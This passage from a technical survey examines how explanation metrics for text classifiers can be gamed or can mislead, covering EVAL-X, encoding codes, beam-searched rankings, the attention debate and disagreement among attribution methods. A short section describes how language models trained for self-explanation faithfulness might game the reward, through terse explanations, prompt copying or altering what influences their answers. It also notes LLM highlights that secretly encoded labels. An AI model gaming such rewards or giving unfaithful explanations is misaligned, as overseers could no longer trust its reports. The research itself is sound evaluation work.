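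*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduces EVAL-X to address a different form of gaming. It can occur in systems where one network, the selector, picks out part of the input and a second network, the predictor, classifies using only that part. The two networks usually train together and can develop a code, even though the design looks transparent because the predictor sees nothing else. For example, the selector could work out the label from a full review, then highlight a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The predictor would learn to read the punctuation, and the pair would be highly accurate without showing the user any of the evidence.

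Jethani and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, the training objective favours selectors that encode the label in their choice of feature. In this case, the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises larger selections. The selector can then assign one feature to each class and reveal only the feature for the class it has chosen. The predictor can infer the label from the position of the visible feature alone, so the best possible solution never selects more than one feature. The proof covers ideal training, but a method called L2X came close to this solution on images of handwritten digits. It selected one pixel per image, and its predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy.

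To catch such codes, EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator network that never trains with the selector. It learns from inputs masked at random, each paired with the correct label:

$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\log q_{\eta}(y \mid m(x,s))\bigr],$$

where $s$ keeps or masks each feature by the toss of a coin, $m(x,s)$ is the masked input, and $q_\eta$ is the evaluator's probability for the correct label. Because the coin tosses have nothing to do with the label, the evaluator can't learn anything from the pattern of masks. It has to rely on the content of whatever remains visible. ROAR lacks this safeguard, since a model retrained on selected inputs can learn the selector's code.

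The test compares the evaluator's accuracy on the selected features with the predictor's. For L2X's single pixels, the predictor's accuracy was 96.0% and the evaluator's was 11.4%, which is close to guessing among ten digits. For REAL-X, a method from the same paper, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. This result gives REAL-X less independent support than it appears to, because REAL-X trains its own predictor in the same way as the evaluator and selects features to suit that predictor. It therefore comes close to maximising the score directly.

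### Two codes that pass the test

Hsia and colleagues then designed two codes that EVAL-X doesn't detect. Here they count an explanation as encoding the prediction if it depends on the predicted label but on nothing else from the model.

Their first code needs only word counts from the training data. For each word $t$ and label $y$, they compute how much more often the word appears with that label than with the others:

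$$\text{ratio}(t, y) = \frac{\text{frequency of } t \text{ in texts with label } y}{\text{frequency of } t \text{ in texts with other labels}}.$$

The method runs the classifier on a new review and highlights the $k$ words in the review with the highest frequency ratios for the predicted label. If "superb" is four times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones, it will rank high whenever the model predicts "positive", whether or not the model used the word.

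On Movies the predictor was 92.5% accurate. The evaluator's accuracy on the highlighted words depended on how many there were:

| Words highlighted | Evaluator accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 83.7 |
| 20 | 89.4 |
| 50 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 92.4 |

Jethani and colleagues expect encoding to cause a sharp decline in accuracy but don't give a number. Hsia and colleagues set the limit at a 10% drop. By that standard, EVAL-X detects the code with one or five words but not with ten, 50 or 100. The results for 50 and 100 words are well within the limit, but the result for ten is only just within it and varied by about five points between evaluators trained with different random seeds.

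The second code exploits the evaluator. Anyone who has its weights can try the words of a review one at a time and highlight one for which the evaluator returns the predicted label. If the review contains such a word, highlighting that word alone is enough to avoid a drop in accuracy. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection. Hsia and colleagues trained four substitute evaluators on the same data with different seeds and chose words by majority vote. On an evaluator they had not consulted, accuracy was 83.0% with 50 words and 91.0% with 100.

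The word-count code works because random masking removes the information in the highlights' positions but not in the choice of words. Take a mixed review, "The acting is great. The plot is dreadful." If the classifier predicts "positive", the code highlights "great", and if it predicts "negative", the code highlights "dreadful". The evaluator receives only that word, which is good evidence for the predicted label, so it predicts the same label. But the highlight hides that the review contained evidence for both labels, and the word was selected only because the label was already known.

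Whether this counts as a failure depends on what EVAL-X is for. "Great" is evidence that a review is positive, so highlighting it gives accurate information to a user who wants to know what in the text supports the label. EVAL-X measures that kind of support fairly well, but it can't measure faithfulness, because it uses only a label from the classifier being explained. In *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, Puli et al. (2024) define encoding as the predictive power an explanation has beyond the values it displays. They prove that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X reliably ranks explanations without encoding above those with it, and propose a replacement, STRIPE-X, that does. STRIPE-X found encoding in highlights that a large language model had chosen for film reviews, even though the prompt had asked for explanations that avoid it.

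### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah start from much the same observation as Ju and colleagues, that removal metrics favour some explanation methods by construction, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, they ask, why do researchers invent methods such as LIME for other reasons and then check how well they happen to score? It would be more direct to search for the explanation with the highest score. They say that an explanation $e^*$ solves a metric $M$ on an input $x$ if

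$$M(x, e^*) \ge M(x, e) \quad \text{for every possible explanation } e,$$

and they call a metric solvable when such an explanation can be found.

No search is necessary for two metrics, because leave-one-out is already optimal. The first is the rank correlation between each token's attribution and the drop in confidence when only that token is deleted. Leave-one-out uses that drop as its attribution, so the correlation is exactly 1. The second metric checks whether deleting the top-ranked token changes the predicted label. Leave-one-out gives the top rank to the token whose deletion lowers confidence most, so if deleting any single token changes the label, deleting this one should.

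The second half of the proof holds only for two classes. With three classes and confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting one word might give 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which leaves the label unchanged. Deleting a different word instead might give 0.45, 0.55 and 0, which changes the label even though confidence in the original label falls less. Zhou and Shah's experiments use two classes, so their results are unaffected.

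Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do require a search, and the test sentences, which average 19 words, are too long for an exhaustive one. Zhou and Shah maximise the difference between the two scores, which simplifies in the same way as for a single set of highlights:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(\text{top } l \text{ words only}) - f(\text{text without the top } l \text{ words})\bigr],$$

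where $L$ is the number of words and $f$ the confidence in the predicted class. The sum adds one contribution for each step down the ranking, so a partial ranking already has a partial score. This makes it possible to use beam search, the procedure with which Edin and colleagues estimate the limits of AOPC. Zhou and Shah keep the 100 best partial rankings at each step. At the end they shift the numbers so that, as far as possible, words that count against the prediction come out negative.

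They ran it on film-review sentences with a RoBERTa classifier, removing words by deletion:

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

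The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. A version that kept only one candidate at each step took 0.38 seconds and still reached 0.717. LIME attained 92% of the comprehensiveness found by the full search, which targeted that metric directly.

### Did the search overfit?

Goodhart's law predicts that an explanation optimised directly for a benchmark's metric should be poor in other respects. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this in several ways and concluded that the concern is mostly unfounded.

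Zhou and Shah first scored the same explanations on four other metrics. Beam search did best on the share of words that must be removed before the label changes (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME). It was close to the best on how often removing the top word changes the label (25.0%, against 26.4% for leave-one-out). Its correlation with the effects of single-word deletions was only 0.438, behind LIME's 0.527 and leave-one-out's guaranteed 1. Random rankings won on the fourth metric, which they argue has a basic flaw. These comparisons show that the rankings don't depend on one particular formula. But all the metrics use the same model's responses to the same kind of deletion, so an explanation that exploited the model's odd behavior on broken sentences could do well on all of them.

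Zhou and Shah next checked whether the beam search had found rankings that scored well only by accident. A search might rank a word highly because it has a large effect in one specific fragment, even if it has hardly any effect elsewhere. LIME and SHAP are less exposed to this because they average over many fragments. If the search had relied on such coincidences, small changes to the ranking should ruin its score. Zhou and Shah added random noise to each word's rank, with a standard deviation of up to 4 places. The comprehensiveness of the beam-search rankings fell slightly faster than that of the other methods' rankings but was still the highest at the largest noise level, so any overfitting of this sort was slight.

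In the strongest check, Zhou and Shah replaced the labels with random ones and inserted words or sentences that revealed the new label, so a model trained on this data had to rely on the insertions. They then measured what share of the planted words an explanation ranked at the top. When they inserted single words, beam search, LIME and leave-one-out all found every one. When they inserted whole sentences in only one class, beam search found the largest share, 0.92, against 0.84 for LIME. When both classes received planted sentences, beam search's share was 0.67, behind LIME and leave-one-out (0.72 each) and the plain gradient (0.70).

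Zhou and Shah attribute this to the metric's better match with the first design. In that design, only positive texts contain a planted sentence, so deleting it leaves a text that looks exactly like a negative one. In the second, both classes contain one, so deleting it leaves a text that belongs to neither. The plain gradient's results also give reason for caution about the metrics. It had the lowest comprehensiveness of any real method but found more of the planted sentences than SHAP in both designs.

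This last check differs from the others because the explanation method doesn't have access to the answer. Zhou and Shah compare it with ordinary accuracy tests, where the evaluator holds correct labels that the model doesn't have access to. Comprehensiveness, by contrast, uses only the model and the text. The explanation method has both, so it can compute its own score and search for a higher one.

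### Changing the model or changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues treat optimisation of these metrics as an exploit, while Zhou and Shah recommend it to practitioners. Their results are compatible because Hsia and colleagues change how the model responds to the test inputs without changing the highlights, whereas Zhou and Shah optimise the highlights for a fixed model.

When the model is fixed, a higher score still means that the ranking better identifies the words whose deletion changes the model's output, so using a search to find such a ranking isn't cheating. Hsia and colleagues agree in principle that optimising a metric within its rules is not mere gaming, since benchmarks exist to encourage it. They give the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where lowering the error rate required real advances in computer vision. The search also leaves little room for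 abuse, because it can only change how the words of one sentence are ranked.

When the model can change, the score puts little constraint on its behaviour, because the wrapper can assign any confidence to any fragment, regardless of how the model classifies whole reviews. Beam search would not prevent this. On a wrapped model, it would presumably favour the words that trigger the detector soonest, so the resulting explanation would describe the detector accurately but be useless for understanding the sentiment classifier. People can also manipulate the explanations, for example by building a model whose attributions hide its reliance on a sensitive feature. Zhou and Shah warn that explanations found by search may be vulnerable to this too.

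Zhou and Shah's argument holds if a good explanation is defined by its comprehensiveness on a given model, since their search then finds the best one. The wrapper is a reason to reject that definition, because it shows that two models can treat ordinary text identically and have very different comprehensiveness for identical highlights. Zhou and Shah also don't rely entirely on the metrics. They point out that any explanation method can be made into a metric on which it comes first, by scoring other explanations on how closely they resemble its own. They would prefer to judge explanations by whether they make a measurable difference to people who use them.

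### When training changes both

Language models that explain themselves in words remove the separation, because a single network produces both the answer and the explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) formally defines gaming for this setting. An experimenter inserts something into the prompt and records whether it changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. A metric is $\alpha$-gameable if some model can score $\alpha$ even though whether it mentions an insertion is statistically independent of whether the insertion changed the answer. The counterfactual test measures the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention. It is 1-gameable on every dataset, because a model that mentions every insertion gets a perfect score.

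A metric that also penalises needless mentions is harder to game. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used one as a training target in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They rewarded two models of about 8 billion parameters each when an explanation mentioned an inserted phrase that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't. The correlation between the phrases' effects on answers and their mentions in explanations rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset not used in training.

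They also listed in advance two ways a model might cheat: writing very short explanations to avoid mentioning anything irrelevant, or copying so much of the prompt that it would almost certainly mention the insertion. They tracked explanation length and overlap with the prompt, and report that neither trick explains the gains. Perhaps more revealingly, the improvement was largely limited to the type of insertion used in training. Llama showed some transfer from random words to phrases stating the user's opinion but none in the other direction, and Qwen showed none in either. A model that had learned to report its influences in general should have done better. The models could also have earned part of the reward by changing which phrases affect their answers, since the reward requires only that effects and mentions agree.

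### Declaring the gaming risk

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose that every paper introducing a metric for explainable AI (XAI) include a standard form. They reviewed eleven surveys of such metrics and found that papers often fail to state what a metric is supposed to measure or where it is valid. The form covers, among other things, the metric's assumptions, evidence that it works, known failures and conflicts with other metrics. It also has a "gaming risk" field for describing how a method could get a high score without improving the property the metric is meant to capture.

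The one example card is for deletion AUC, the area under the curve of the model's confidence as features are removed. Under gaming risk, the card describes a method that picks features because masking them makes the input look unnatural, so confidence falls for the wrong reason. This is a real risk, but it comes from the explanation method. The card doesn't mention that someone could change the model instead, even though it came three years after the first version of Hsia and colleagues' paper. It also treats a high score as good, whereas a lower area is normally better for this metric because it means confidence fell quickly. The template has no field for the direction of the score, and adding one would be useful given the confusion over the sign of sufficiency.

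Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest attaching the cards to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences use, and having reviewers check that authors have filled in the important fields. They would let language models draft the factual entries but leave gaming risk to the authors. But authors may not be the best people to find weaknesses in their own metric. Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect encoded predictions, and if they had filled in a card honestly in 2021, they would probably have written that it did. Two years later, a different group that was trying to break EVAL-X published the word-count code that gets past it.

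## Why agreement between methods does not show that they are correct

A researcher who distrusts removal scores can compare explanation methods with one another instead. However, if two methods built on different principles highlight the same words, that does not prove that those words mattered, nor is a new method necessarily wrong if its highlights match none of the established ones. Inferring correctness from agreement and error from disagreement played a large part in a dispute about attention weights.

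### The attention debate

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They trained BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, to classify texts, answer questions and judge sentence pairs. For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. They repeated the comparison on a simpler model that processes each word separately and takes a weighted average. The ranges below cover the different classes in each dataset.

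| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
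| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

In the BiLSTM, gradients and leave-one-out generally matched each other better than either matched attention. Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent network is responsible. By the time the model computes attention, the value at each position can contain information from the whole text, so a high weight at the position of "waste" isn't necessarily a high weight on the word "waste". The averaging model doesn't mix words in this way, and its correlations are much higher.

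In their other test, Jain and Wallace kept the words fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the BiLSTM attended strongly to "waste". They found a different set of weights that concentrated on "was" and left the output unchanged at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

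Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlations convincing but dispute this second test. The alternative weights were tuned separately for each text while the rest of the network stayed frozen, so no trained model produces them. They also argue that attention offers an explanation, not the only one, so finding another doesn't make it false. That argument seems to apply to the correlations too, because if several explanations can be valid, a mismatch with gradients doesn't refute attention.

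Their own experiments had mixed results. They trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. On IMDb, one such model reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, where the maximum possible difference is about 0.69. Trained models can therefore produce alternative attention patterns, though less extreme ones than those Jain and Wallace constructed.

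Wiegreffe and Pinter then used preset attention weights in a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On IMDb, its F1 was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. They conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. But this result, like ROAR's, comes from a different network, so it is stronger evidence about the data than about how the original model reached its predictions.

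They also tested whether the models needed attention. On 20 Newsgroups, where attention agreed least with the other measures, giving every word equal weight lowered F1 only from 0.942 to 0.934. If the weights hardly affect accuracy, training may do little to make them informative, which may help explain the low correlations. This can't be the whole explanation, because attention matters just as little on AG News, where the correlations are ordinary.

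*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate over attention mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers, the networks behind current language models. Later work hasn't settled the debate. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. It isolates the components of the attention matrices that have an effect, and claims that these give minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output. If the claim holds, it supports attention as an explanation better than a match with gradients would, because it concerns what attention does inside the model.

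Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention correlates well with other importance measures, and studied whether showing people the attention weights increased their trust in the model and reliance on it. They still concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. Trust is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so their result doesn't show that the weights were unfaithful.

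### Disagreement among the established methods

Jain and Wallace said that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. Some later papers were less careful and presented a higher correlation with a few attribution methods as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) therefore checked how well the attribution methods correlate with one another.

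They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. They tested a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, using 500 test texts for each of three trained copies. For DistilBERT they used attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers into one number per token. Some of the average Kendall correlations follow.

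| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI | BiLSTM, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
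| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

On DistilBERT, the only pairs of methods that agree even moderately are those that share an implementation. The two versions of SHAP approximate the same quantity, but their rankings of the words in SST-2 sentences are almost unrelated.

If poor agreement with other methods is a reason to reject attention, the same results are also a reason to reject LIME, an established method, on four of the five datasets. For DistilBERT on IMDb, attention's average correlation with the five attribution methods is 0.19, while LIME's average correlation with attention and the other four is 0.09. Attention's average is also higher on MNLI, SNLI and Quora question pairs, and LIME's is higher only on SST-2.

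Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop evaluating attention by rank correlation. They object that rank correlation assumes a single ideal ranking of the words, when many rankings may be plausible. For example, when two sentences contradict each other, it is hard to say which of the two conflicting words is more important. They suggest trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations align with intuition, but this tests plausibility and can't replace a test of faithfulness.

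### What a rank correlation counts

Some of the disagreement comes from the measure. Kendall's correlation takes every pair of words in a text and checks whether the two methods put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs in opposite orders, and no ties among the $n$ words,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ gives every pair of words equal weight, including pairs that both methods score close to zero. Suppose two methods rank the same two words highest in a 20-word sentence, in the same order, and give the other 18 words scores close to zero, in unrelated orders. Of the 190 pairs, 37 include at least one of the top two words, and the methods agree on all of them. Agreements and disagreements among the other 153 pairs cancel out on average, so $\tau$ is about $37/190 = 0.19$. In a review of 179 words, the average length in the IMDb dataset, the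 same agreement about the top two words gives a $\tau$ of about 0.02.

Neely and colleagues show an SST-2 sentence where nearly all the methods highlight "technically" and the heat maps look alike. A reader would probably say that these explanations agree, but their average correlation is 0.01.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words may add noise, but argued that the noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out as much as it lowers their correlations with attention, and it didn't. This argument holds only if the small scores are equally random for all three measures. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to changes in the input, so they may rank even the unimportant words similarly. The comparison with the averaging model is better evidence, because its texts contain just as many irrelevant words, yet its correlations are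 much higher.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to agreement. The correlation between attention and gradients was significant in nearly all IMDb reviews but in fewer than 60% of SST sentences, although the average correlation was slightly higher on SST. Long texts have so many pairs of words that even a weak correlation becomes significant.

### Comparing only the top features

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Most looked at the five to ten features with the highest scores, and 24 thought that the raw scores from different methods weren't comparable.

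From the interviews, Krishna and colleagues developed six measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k},$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of top $k$ features. Rank agreement counts a feature only if it also has the same position in both rankings. Sign agreement requires instead that the feature push the prediction in the same direction in both explanations, and signed rank agreement requires both. The last two measures compare rankings of features that the user selects, either by rank correlation or by the share of pairs in the same order.

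Comparing only the top $k$ features removes most of the noise from unimportant words, but the result depends on $k$. If only two words in a text matter and $k$ is 5, the other three places go to words with scores near zero, so two methods that agree on both important words could have a feature agreement of only 0.4. Rank agreement is stricter because it counts only words that are in the same place in both rankings. If one method ranks four words as "great, superb, beautiful, movie" and the other as "movie, great, superb, beautiful", feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 0.

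The agreement expected by chance also varies. Two random selections of $k$ features out of $n$ share $k/n$ of their features on average. On COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features. Random explanations would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and no two explanations could score below 0.6. The paper's limit for non-trivial disagreement is 0.75, only slightly above chance. For news sentences they used 11 words, about a quarter of the average text, so chance agreement is about 0.25.

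On those news sentences, with a recurrent classifier, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the input value. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP both treated each image as a set of large regions, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, worked with single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. The two pairs also consist of different methods, so the size of the units is only one possible explanation for the gap.

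### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on COMPAS, selected for strong disagreement, and asked which explanation they would rely on. About half worked in industry and half in academia, and 12 had also taken part in the interviews. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was shown and gradient times input only 7.0%.

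Their reasons had little to do with whether the explanations were accurate for the model at hand. In 33% of cases they cited features of the method itself, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In 32% they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The preference for KernelSHAP is therefore mostly evidence of its reputation.

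In the paper, 12 of the 14 participants (86%) who said that they encountered disagreements between methods at work resolved them with ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them. Seven used personal rules such as choosing a favourite method, five had no way of deciding, and the other two suggested using a metric such as fidelity. Given the problems with metrics, these two may not have had a much better basis for their choice.

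### From agreement to correctness

Agreement between methods seems convincing because independent mistakes rarely coincide. The following calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much the value of agreement as evidence depends on that independence. A text has ten tokens, one of which is the most important to the model. Each of two methods identifies that token with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random.

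If the methods are independent, both are right with probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Both are wrong with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$, but they pick the same wrong token in only one ninth of those cases. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16/9} \approx 0.95.$$

If the second method always copies the first, the two always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence and the chance that they are correct stays at 0.60. If it copies half the time and is otherwise independent, the chance is about 0.70. The methods can also make the same mistakes without any copying. In the last row of the table, they are independent, but both pick the same misleading token, such as a final full stop, whenever they are wrong.

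| Relation between the two methods | How often they agree | Chance of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, random errors | 38% | 95% |
| One copies the other half the time | 69% | 70% |
| One always copies the other | 100% | 60% |
| Independent, but errors always fall on the same token | 52% | 69% |

From the first row to the third, agreement becomes more frequent and the chance of being right falls. Accurate methods can also agree often. Two independent methods that are each right 83% of the time would agree about 69% of the time, as often as the methods in the second row, but they would be right in more than 99% of the cases where they agreed. A researcher who observes 69% agreement can't tell these two situations apart without already knowing how accurate the methods are, which the comparison was supposed to show.

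Real methods fail to be independent in all of these ways. Grad-SHAP agrees with integrated gradients largely because it builds on that method. LIME, leave-one-out and KernelSHAP use different formulas, but if all three replace removed words with the same mask token, their scores can all reflect the model's reaction to the mask instead of the importance of the masked word. Methods can also share a limitation because of their output format. For example, all methods that give each token a single number fail to represent how "not" and "bad" interact in "not bad".

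*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) traces the relations between eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. It shows that all eight fit a simple function $g$ to the model $f$ near the input $x$. In outline, each of them solves

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\bigl[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\bigr],$$

where $\xi$ is a random perturbation, $Z$ is the distribution that defines the neighbourhood of $x$, and $\ell$ is a loss that measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ there. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method is optimal for every neighbourhood.

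Agreement between two methods can be informative only if they approximate the same model. It is uninformative when they also share a neighbourhood and a loss, because they will then give similar answers whether or not that neighbourhood suits the question. If methods with quite different neighbourhoods give the same answer, the model is probably almost linear around the input, and the choice between them matters little there.

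Across the experiments, methods tended to agree less on more complex models, which are the ones people most need explained. Attention matched gradients better in the averaging model than in the BiLSTM, and the attribution methods agreed more on the BiLSTM than on DistilBERT. Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement on tabular data was about as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, or stronger.

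### Disagreement without error

Methods can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. Take the linear model

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

with the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 10$. The gradient gives 2 and 0.5, so it ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input gives 2 and 5, so it ranks $x_2$ first. Both are exactly right, because the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a variable, while gradient times input measures how much the variable contributes to the present output.

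Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would also give 2 and 5 here, and SmoothGrad would give 2 and 0.5. Krishna and colleagues found the same grouping on COMPAS. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, while pairs from different groups consistently disagreed more. The result of a majority vote among these methods would depend on how many from each group were included.

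Zhou and Shah's sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" shows how this could happen in text. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0.9 if at least one of the three adjectives is present, plus 0.1 if "movie" is present. Deleting any one adjective doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out gives all three a score of 0 and "movie" a score of 0.1. The Shapley value splits the 0.9 equally among the adjectives, so each scores 0.3 and "movie" scores 0.1. Leave-one-out therefore ranks "movie" first of the four words, while the Shapley value ranks it last.

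A method that looks for the smallest set of words sufficient for an output of at least 0.9 could return any one of the adjectives. One run might highlight "great" and another "superb", and both would be correct. All of these results follow from the same known function and differ only because the methods measure different things.

### Averaging over methods

One response to disagreement is to combine the explanations. The simplest procedure described in *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts each method's scores to ranks and averages the ranks for each feature. Using ranks avoids comparing scores that are on different scales. But if the methods measure different things, the average may not measure any of them. In the linear example above, averaging the ranks from the gradient and gradient times input gives a tie between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is wrong for both measures.

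Pirie and colleagues see treating all methods equally as a weakness, so they give more weight to methods that agree with the others. They measure agreement either by the overlap in top features or by checking whether inputs with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another. This weighting assumes that a method in the majority is more reliable, and it favours methods that are closely related to others in the group.

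The correlations that Neely and colleagues report for DistilBERT on IMDb show how large this effect can be. Suppose a researcher combines the five attribution methods and weights each by its average Kendall correlation with the other four. LIME would get 9% of the total weight, and each of the others between 21% and 25%. Those four form two related pairs, integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, while LIME is not closely related to any of them. If the researcher left out the two SHAP versions, LIME's weight would rise to 27%, although its explanations would not change. *AGREE* uses a more complex weighting, but any weighting by overlap could have the same problem.

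Pirie and colleagues test their procedure by using the combined importance scores as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour predictor, which classifies a case by its similarity to known cases. They then observe how the predictor's performance changes. This shows whether the scores identify features that are useful for prediction, but a feature can be useful for prediction even if the model being explained ignored it.

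Averaging reduces random error. LIME draws random samples, so its scores vary from run to run, and averaging many runs brings them closer to what LIME would return with unlimited samples. But averaging does not remove any bias introduced by the sampling rule or the replacement token, because every run has that bias.

### Consistency across similar inputs

A related test relies on the prediction assumption and compares one method's explanations of two similar texts with the same predicted label. ExplainFooler, which Ju and colleagues discuss, searches for small wording changes that keep the label but alter the explanations from integrated gradients and LIME. Changing fewer than 10% of the words on average reduced the rank correlation between the old and new explanations by more than 20%, and its developers concluded that both methods are fragile.

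To support their objection that the model's reasoning may really have changed, Ju and colleagues built a two-part model whose use of evidence they could observe without an attribution method. An extractor selects about 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence, and a classifier predicts the sentiment from only those words. They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the predicted label but changed the extractor's selection as much as possible.

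With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had an altered version whose selected words had no overlap with the original selection, even when synonyms were counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%. In those cases, a faithful explanation of the classifier would have to change completely, and a consistency test would count that change as a fault.

The experiment shows that the objection can apply, but not how often it does. SST-2 sentences average 19 words, so the extractor selects only about four, and all four can change fairly easily. An ordinary BERT classifier uses the whole sentence and may change its reasoning more gradually. The extractor also reads the whole sentence and trains jointly with the classifier, so its selection could encode the label, as in the systems that Jethani and colleagues describe. In that case, a different selection would not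 necessarily mean different reasoning.

Ju and colleagues suggest making the test fairer by using models trained to resist such replacements and leaving out low-confidence predictions. A cleaner check is to run a method twice on the same model and text. Any difference must come from the method, because the computation it explains hasn't changed. This check can detect random variation in LIME, but a method that always highlights the first word of a text would pass it.

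Instability matters even when the explanation method isn't at fault. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation of a single prediction gives no information about a complex decision function unless the reader also knows that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. It also expresses doubt that such explanations, in their current form, could be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act. If synonyms really do change the model's reasoning, a correct explanation of one review tells a reader little about how the model will handle a slightly different one. A consistency test can therefore show how far a reader may generalise from an explanation, but not whether the explanation is faithful.

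### When agreement is evidence

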